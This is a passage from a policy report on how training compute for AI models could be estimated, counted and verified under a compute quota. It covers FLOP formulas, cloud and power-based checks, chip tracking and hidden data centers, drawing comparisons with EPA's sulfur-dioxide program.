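EPA can check a smokestack monitor against a second set of instruments. Nobody has a reference instrument for FLOP, so every figure for training compute is an estimate that somebody calculated from other quantities. The usual methods start either from the model and its training data or from the chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two. (One of them is Lennart Heim, whose 2024 paper on thresholds has the same main title.)

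### Counting from the model and its data

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, the numbers that training adjusts. That makes two FLOP per parameter. During training the chips then work backward through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. With P parameters and D tokens of training data, training compute is therefore

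C ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of handling long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula is about 6 percent too low.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so P in the formula has to count only those in use. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 60 billion at a time needs about a tenth of the FLOP that the formula gives for all 600 billion. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains only the rest, each frozen parameter takes four FLOP per token instead of six.

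A developer can do this calculation before training starts. Erben and colleagues say developers settle the training plan a few days to two weeks before a run, so they would know by then how much quota to buy. But a regulator needs the model's design and the size of its data set to do the calculation, and developers often keep these secret.

### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips (N), the peak speed of each chip (H), the running time in seconds (L) and the utilization (U), the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve:

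C = N × H × L × U

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. The chips would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent utilization, and 1.9 × 10^26 at 25 percent.

Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues report that language model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 percent of peak, so the same 90 days could amount to anywhere from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Broken hardware matters much less. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, but when Meta trained Llama 3, failures every three hours reduced utilization by only an estimated 1 percent.

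A chip's peak speed also depends on how it stores numbers. It can use 16 bits per number or, less precisely, 8, and at 8 bits it typically performs twice as many operations per second. If the developer in the example used 8-bit numbers at 25 percent utilization, an inspector who assumed 16 bits would miss half of the 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. When a chip uses several formats, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest one. This may overstate the total, much as EPA's substitute values for missing data do.

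A quota would also give developers a reason to change the arithmetic their models use. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with one-bit operations and additions. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate, based on the energy these operations use, that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. A run that would have counted as 10^26 FLOP would then count as about 3 × 10^24. A law that caps floating-point operations therefore has to define what counts as one.

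The tolerance for a stack monitor is 10 percent. By comparison, the compute estimate for the 100,000 chips is three times as high at 60 percent utilization as at 20 percent. The difference between the estimates at 25 and 50 percent would be worth about $1.2 billion at the earlier example's price of $60 million per 10^25 FLOP.

### Developers, inspectors and outsiders

That spread applies to somebody who doesn't know the utilization. The developer knows it or can find it out, because chips are its largest expense and it has logs of what they did. It also knows the model's design and the number of tokens. A developer that wants an accurate count can probably get within several percent, though Erben and colleagues stress that both methods only approximate the true number, which also depends on details such as how software translates the training code for the chip.

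Current law requires less precision. The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for the AI Act let a developer choose its method if, in its best judgment, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. One reason for the wide margin is that developers may have to report before training ends. The margin does little harm when the estimate is used only to determine whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP, since most models aren't close to that threshold. Under a quota of 10^26 FLOP, however, 30 percent would be worth $180 million at the same price. The guidelines also have no equivalent of EPA's correction for monitors that read low, so a developer whose estimates were always 25 percent below the true figure would not have to adjust them.

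An inspector can ask for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues plot the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Other work they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. That test would catch a crude false report, but a developer that halved both its reported utilization and its reported token count would submit two estimates that agreed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector without access to the hardware can only look for inconsistencies in what the developer hands over.

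Electricity use offers a third figure to compare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-class chips, so a site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days has probably run around 100,000 chips. This confirms N and L but gives much less information about U.

An outsider usually has to guess at least two of the four numbers. Llama 3.1 405B can serve as a test because Meta disclosed that training used 16,384 H100s. Frontier training runs usually last two to four months, so somebody who knew only the number of chips would estimate between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixfold range. A middle guess of 90 days at 40 percent utilization gives 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 25 percent above the detailed figure.

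OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, but press reports put its cluster at about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The same assumptions give 8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider couldn't tell from the chip count alone whether GPT-4 exceeded the EU's threshold. For the closed models of 2026, outsiders often don't have even a leaked chip count. Any public estimate for these models is best read as a range whose top is several times its bottom, and nobody can check it until the developer publishes a figure. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of training compute.

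An outsider can also estimate training compute from a model's test results, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that a developer has declared to be well below a threshold. It would be a poor way to check a developer's compute against its allowances, because a developer that found a more efficient training method would appear to have underreported its compute.

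### Deciding what belongs to a training run

A ton of sulfur dioxide counts as emitted if it leaves the stack, but someone has to decide which computation counts toward a model's training total. That decision can change the total by more than any measurement error.

Deciding which activities to count toward training compute has become harder since the EU drafted its law. At that time, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, for synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, called for clear standards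 in *Measuring Training Compute*. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the question of which activities count is still unresolved.

The European Commission settled much of the question of which computation counts as training compute under the AI Act. Its general rule is that a developer should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule, which counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training signals that depend on that model's current state.

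Suppose a developer does the following work to build one model. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Activity | Used | Counted by the Commission | Counted by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the answers the model writes for it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
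| Training a separate model to grade answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the larger parent model | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22.5 | 8 | 7 |

The Commission's list doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the general rule seems to cover it. Failed experiments are exempt because they help the model only through what the staff learn from them. But if the developer restarted from a saved copy of a failed run, the compute used to produce that copy would presumably count, because the guidelines include the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

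The two approaches treat synthetic data differently. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would count none of it, since many models can reuse the same data and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated a text. The Commission accepts part of this argument and exempts data that is publicly accessible. A developer could therefore exclude this compute by publishing the data, but its rivals could then use the data too.

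The counts differ most for models assembled from other models. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the guidelines appear to give 10^26, because they include the training of all the parts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, 10^25, because they think combining models mostly pools abilities the parts already have. They accept that developers might use this to hide FLOP, and would reconsider if anyone did.

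Both sets of rules are meant to show how capable one model is likely to be, so they fit a cap on total computation badly. If a quota law copied the Commission's rules, the developer in the table would have to cover 8 units for this model, plus 10 for the parent if the law also counted models that the developer never released. The other 4.5 units would not be counted. A quota could instead count everything that runs on a company's chips. This suits the hardware method, which can't separate one kind of work from another on the same chip, but the count would then include computation used to serve customers. Larsen and Dean's scheme of logging each job by its purpose would avoid this, but their 6 percent error is an untested projection.

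Compute is also harder to measure when a developer splits a training run across several sites. The Commission's list doesn't mention this problem, though its hardware formula adds up all the chips a developer used. Suppose the developer in the chip example divides its 100,000 chips among 20 sites. At 25 percent utilization, each site performs 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, just under the EU threshold, while the whole run is still 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would have to count compute by company rather than by site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments that want to cheat on a treaty to spread their work this way, and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

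### Cloud companies' records

The most mature way to check a developer's declared training compute uses the customer usage records that cloud companies already keep for billing. A regulator could multiply the number of chips a developer rented by their peak speed and the hours rented to get an upper limit on the developer's training compute. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible now.

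The check's weaknesses are legal and commercial. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help. A developer could rent from several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. The check is also less reliable when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google, because the firm would in effect be confirming its own figures.

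### Power and network readings

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether one can tell what a chip is doing from the electricity it draws. A probe clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded the current for 23.4 hours. During that time the chip either trained a small language model with 168 million parameters or did permitted work, which meant answering prompts with the model or sitting idle.

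Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. He tried five ways to disguise training, such as alternating it with answering prompts, running both at once, and varying its rhythm. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that he hid in a day of permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

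Two other teams took a different approach and taught a program to recognize training from labeled examples. Kimpson summarizes their results:

| Study (2026) | Signal | Accuracy on ordinary work | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by the chip | 97% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own activity data, nine types of chip | 98% | 43% |

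In both studies, the hardest disguise to detect was a light form of fine-tuning, diluted to make it less conspicuous. A program that learns from examples does worst on disguises absent from those examples, which is the main argument for Kimpson's method.

Kimpson's method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work, and he showed that an operator could spoil it. The detector sets its alarm level from 340 windows of permitted work, about 28 minutes. When he added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, the detector no longer caught one of the disguised runs at all. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an undisguised run would have concluded that it was working. An inspector would need to control the chip closely while making the recording. Kimpson didn't test the detector against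 an operator who adapts the disguises to it.

False alarms could become a serious problem at scale. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of 100,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a site with a single power meter. It models the site's load as one large training run on top of many smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and compares this with the same site running inference in place of the large run. Detecting the large run means finding its periodic pattern in the total load, which is harder because the smaller runs have patterns in the same frequency range.

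Power readings show whether chips are training, but a quota also requires knowing how much training they do. An inspector who trusted the detector could multiply the hours spent training by the chips' peak speed, but this again gives only an upper limit. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because it is mostly inference, so a detector that classifies answering prompts as permitted work would probably classify it the same way.

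Network traffic could in principle help distinguish training from answering prompts, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate prompts. To limit training directly, Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection fast enough to carry text but too slow for joint training. They think existing technology would need only minor changes, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Such a limit would prevent a large pre-training run without measuring anything, but groups of chips could still generate answers for reinforcement learning.

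### Rerunning part of the declared work

A developer normally saves copies of a model as training proceeds. An inspector could start from one copy, repeat the declared training steps on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer had left some of the training out of its records, the two wouldn't match.

The inspector needs to rerun only a sample. If a tenth of the segments in the record are false, rerunning 30 at random gives a 96 percent chance of including at least one false segment. Rerunning a thousandth of the 90-day run on 100,000 chips would take 9,000 chip-days, or 100 chips for 90 days, although a very large model may not run on so few. This is also the only check here that tests the compute count itself, because the inspector can measure the FLOP in one segment and multiply by the number of segments. Rerunning segments can't reveal a model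 that the developer never declared.

Training is hard to repeat exactly because large clusters add numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the rounding differences accumulate. According to *OVIG* (2026), the techniques that make training exactly repeatable can raise its cost or change how it runs. The OVIG system therefore compares the gradients, the adjustments that each training step calculates, and accepts small differences up to a limit set from experiments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company records intermediate results and gives the customer a digital fingerprint of each, so that the company can't alter them later. The customer can then pick any part of the model and any training steps to recheck.

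Cryptographers can also prove that a computation took place without revealing its contents, which would protect the developer's secrets. *OVIG* describes such proofs as still requiring too much computation for routine training of large models. Without them, the inspector needs the model, the data and the code. Scher and Thiergart say that rival governments would need a data center that both trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". A national regulator should find it easier to inspect companies in its own country, since agencies already handle trade secrets.

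### Records kept by the chips

In principle, chips could be used to measure training compute directly. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips log their own activity, and that regulators regularly inspect the logs and track chips from the factory so that none goes missing. Erben and colleagues think this approach could be highly effective, but wrote in 2025 that the technology didn't yet exist.

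Scher and Thiergart describe a version that wouldn't require new chips. A secure processor beside each chip would save snapshots of its memory, which an inspector could compare with the declared work, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one form of this in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The main doubt is security, because *OVIG* notes that AI workloads on today's trusted hardware remain open to some attacks, and a data center's owner has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

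### Use at full scale

As far as published work shows, none of these technical checks has yet verified a frontier training run. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. The exception is sending inspectors to data centers to count chips, which could start immediately.

Treaty drafters seem to agree on which verification methods are closest to ready. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors, four included checks built into the chip, four included readings from outside the chip, and only three included rerunning declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider all these methods together sufficient for known facilities, because inspectors could switch off the power whenever the measurements left doubt. That may be acceptable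 for a ban on dangerous training. But a quota gives the developer a right to use its share, so a regulator that cut the power whenever the figures were unclear would be taking away something the developer had paid for.

A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which a data center registers all its chips' work and shows that too few hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. If the regulator also counted gaps in the logs as if the chips had run at full speed, a developer that could prove nothing about its 100,000 chips would need quota for 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the 1.9 × 10^26 it used, at an extra cost of $3.5 billion. This would give the developer a strong reason to make its logs easy to verify, and the regulator could calculate the usage to count for any gap from only the number of chips, their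 peak speed and the time. The method would still miss any chips the developer had hidden.

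## Counts of developers, data centers and chips

A regulator can use logs, power readings and reruns only to check hardware it knows about. Congress avoided this problem in 1990 because it could list the 263 Phase I units by name. A compute regulator could try to list developers, data centers or chips. In 2025 about a dozen companies had trained very large models, the world probably had several hundred large data centers, and chipmakers had sold AI hardware equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s.

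### Developers above a size limit

Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly known models had used at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Twelve companies had trained them. OpenAI accounted for eight, Google for six and Anthropic for five. The other nine companies were Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and Saudi Aramco. By comparison, 61 utilities owned the Phase I units.

Only two of the 33 models seem to have used more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 and its judgments on nine other models speculative, and calls only nine of the 33 high-precision. It also couldn't rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25. A regulator that could ask the companies for their compute figures would get a more accurate count.

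The count rises quickly as the size limit falls:

| Size limit (FLOP) | Models above it, mid-2025 | Companies that trained them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |
| 10^25 | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | 12, and possibly more |
| 10^23 | At least 324 | No published count |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). There were already more models above 10^23 FLOP than Phase I units, and one of the draft treaties would monitor training runs a tenth of that size. Comparing developers with utilities is more apt than comparing models with generating units, because a developer trains a model once, while a power plant emits every year.

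The number of models above a fixed compute limit also grows over time. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Its median forecasts are probably too low, because its data cover only notable models.

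The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly because the largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest in about 18 months. If a regulator instead covered only models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, the list would stay short. Three models met that test in a typical past year, and Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 11. But a threshold that rises with the largest run is useful only if the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous rises too. If a certain amount of compute is dangerous in itself, the regulator has to keep the threshold fixed and cover hundreds of models.

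### How much of the world's compute the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the five largest developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
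| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at that time, so the five were using a bit under 40 percent. The rest was used for things such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds, smaller developers' models, and cloud customers' work.

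A quota that covered only the five would therefore leave most of the world's AI hardware outside the system, and a newcomer with enough money could rent that hardware. The sulfur program had a mild version of this problem until Phase II added nearly all the other plants.

The gap may close without any new law. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the total, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's kept tripling, their share would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years. The list of developers would then be a better guide to where the compute is, and the market power of a few large traders would be a bigger concern.

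### What made power plants easy to regulate

A coal-fired unit cannot move. Its boiler and turbine weigh thousands of tons, and it needs a rail line or barge dock for coal and transmission lines for its electricity. The owner needs permits to build and run it, and a state commission usually sets the owner's prices. Anybody nearby can see the smokestack. The sulfur comes out where the coal burns, so a utility could not burn coal at one plant and release the emissions somewhere else. It could generate the electricity at another of its plants, but from 2000 that plant was almost certainly on EPA's list too.

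| | Power plant | Large data center | Rented capacity | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in one place | Yes | Yes | The building does, the customer may not | No |
| Needs a permit | Yes | For construction, water and backup generators | No, only a contract | For some exports |
| Visible from outside | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Can send its activity elsewhere | Hardly | Yes, over a network | Yes, by changing provider | Yes, by truck or plane |

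### Data centers

Large data centers are the closest equivalent to power plants. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three signs that distinguish them from warehouses in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. The generators pollute when they run, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and local governments often publish the application. When Epoch's researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for recently cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

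By late November 2026, Epoch AI had listed 99 AI data centers. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose hardware draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the figure could be from 30 to 79 percent.

That is a large improvement on the figure in the July 2026 study by Koopmanschap and Barten, who reported that researchers had located facilities holding only 15 percent of advanced AI chips. They took the 15 percent from Epoch's first list, which, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. A small research group working from public sources tripled its coverage in about a year, even though the total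 kept growing. A government that could demand answers should be able to locate a larger share.

But the sites still missing are probably harder to find. Epoch says it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch also often doesn't know which company is using a site it has found.

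The number of large sites would not overwhelm a regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds drew more than 10 megawatts. The estimate was probably low, and companies have built many more since, but it falls between the 263 units that the Acid Rain Program covered in Phase I and the 3,200 it covered in Phase II. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, at least as many as the installations the EU carbon market covered in its first years.

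### Rented capacity

EPA holds a power plant's owner responsible for its emissions, but the company that owns computing hardware is often not the one that decides how to use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed contracts with Amazon and Google.

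A developer that rents computing capacity can switch data centers without moving any chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Its rival xAI had built Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own use. A regulator that had listed Colossus 1 under xAI would have counted Anthropic's computation against xAI.

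The regulator could make the owners of the machines surrender quota, as the sulfur program did with the owners of power plants, regardless of who bought the electricity. Five companies with good records would then be responsible for most of the world's AI compute. But Google would hold quota that Anthropic and OpenAI need, while competing with both. If developers had to surrender the quota instead, the regulator would have to add up each developer's use across several cloud companies.

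A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a developer's compute use. Cloud companies run copies of OpenAI's models for their own customers, and Epoch thinks that including this work might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent. This matters less if the quota covers only training.

### Chips that can travel

Chips are the hardest of the three to track, because they can be moved by truck and work about as well in one building as in another. Koopmanschap and Barten put the total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. About 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch can name, 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

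These figures are less reliable than an inventory. The total appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates sales through 2025 at about 20 million of those, and the number of physical chips would then differ. Epoch AI explains that its researchers started from chipmakers' sales and divided the total among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Nobody tracked individual chips to their owners. With equivalent information in 1990, the EPA would have known roughly how much coal each utility bought, but not where the utility burned it.

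The estimates also leave out smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024 despite American export controls. According to customs records compared in a later analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove that they were smuggled.

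At about $40,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy at most 75,000 chips. That is a tiny share of the world's stock, and Epoch doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips China would need to catch up. But that many chips could still matter for a limit on training runs, because 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days.

### How small a site can be before it disappears

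Koopmanschap and Barten examine at what size each method of finding a hidden data center stops working. For each size, the table gives their description and the training run that a site that size could finish in 116 days at the same chip speed.

| H100-class chips | Power | Training run in 116 days | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10^26 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
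| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10^25 FLOP | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10^24 FLOP | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite images can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but gives off as much heat as a very large building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with an array of towers stands out. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, towers aren't worth their cost, and owners use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings.

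The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Other methods fail at similar sizes. A utility can see that a customer draws 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A data center that draws 0.1 megawatts is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. The utility would see nothing if the owner generated its own power. The heavy traffic between chips that marks a training run stays inside the building. Seismic sensors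 can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, but they have to be near a site that somebody already suspects.

All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who is trying to might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a compute agreement would fail first at finding undeclared hardware. Enforcement also requires monitoring declared sites and making sure that new chips go only to them, but inspectors can do both chip by chip, so a lower limit raises the cost without making either task impossible. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a declared site or governments could stop chip production, but nobody can cut the power to a site they haven't found. As the limit falls, the sites that matter get smaller and more buildings could contain one. Koopmanschap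 and Barten expect the limit to fall because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, while better chips fit the same computation into less space.

A hidden site matters less under a cap on total compute than under a ban on large training runs. Under the earlier example of a cap of 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would add about 1 percent to the total. Congress accepted a similar gap when it exempted existing generating units of 25 megawatts or less, which emitted little. But the same hidden site could break a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP in four months, and one dangerous model may be enough to cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

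### Control at the source

If governments can't find every data center, they could track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret sites, partly because a developer could split one training run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Splitting runs this way is not yet practical for frontier models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. But companies have had little reason to accept the inconvenience so far, and a strict limit would change that.

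The supply chain is remarkably narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it in four steps:

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML |
| Advanced processors | TSMC makes almost all of them |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC dominates |

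These companies are about as few as the five that made CFCs in the United States. Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten outline, regulators would log every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until workers installed it in a declared data center. They would normally refuse permission to send a chip anywhere else, and would stop production at any factory they couldn't track. Secret factories are not a realistic worry for now, because plants that can make such chips are too large and complex to hide.

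Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two include a cap on chip production.

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which cover many more factories and every pharmacy. The post also reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed several controls on chip sales, including checks on buyers and their customers, as part of a plan to sell some chips to China. Governments are evidently willing to regulate chip sales, but the trade figures for Malaysia suggest that such rules are harder to enforce than to write.

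Every plant in the sulfur program answered to EPA, but controlling AI compute at the source would depend partly on foreign companies. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. The United States can pressure them through its export rules, but it can't simply inspect them. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China, so a system without China's participation would miss much of the new Chinese supply. Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

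### The chips already in use

Tracking new chips doesn't cover those already shipped. This was less of a problem for the ozone program because refrigerators, unlike chips, needed refilling. As the CFCs leaked out, owners needed more, which only a few companies could legally supply, so EPA could ignore the refrigerators people already owned.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing. If these chips could be brought together and each sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, they would perform 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, almost 19 times the compute used to train Grok-3. This is an upper limit on what could be hidden, since no single owner is likely to have close to a million chips. But 10,000 chips, 1 percent of the total, would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

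But the regulator needs to find existing chips only once, provided that no new ones leak, and owners would declare most of them. Since five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, a census could start with their records. Inspectors who count the chips at declared sites could also install cameras, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, to check that none leave. Whistleblowers could help find undeclared chips, because people have to install and run them.

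If the world's stock of chips triples again, as it did in 2025, a million missing chips will fall from 5 percent of the total to less than 2 percent in a year. They would then be a much smaller problem for a cap on total compute, but not for a fixed limit on the size of a training run, because they would be as fast as before.

A national quota on frontier developers could probably work despite these gaps. A company that trains a model in secret has to release it to earn much from it, and a regulator could then ask where the training took place and check the answer against the list of sites. This check would not cover a model that a government trained for its own military or intelligence services, because the government would never have to release it.

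## Trend data on what a unit of compute buys

A regulator that found every chip would still need to know how much danger a given number of FLOP represents. This was simple for sulfur dioxide, because two plants that emit 5,000 tons each do roughly as much harm as one that emits 10,000, apart from the modest effect of where the gas lands.

### Two half-size runs

The danger from a training run depends on what the finished model can do, and the capabilities of separate models don't add together. Suppose models become able to help design a dangerous virus once they are trained with 10^27 FLOP. A developer that uses 10^27 FLOP on one run would produce a dangerous model, while ten developers that use 10^26 FLOP each would need the same total quota without producing any dangerous models.

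Real capabilities probably appear more gradually. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Among models that a developer trained with the same methods and data, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

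C = k × ln(F) + b

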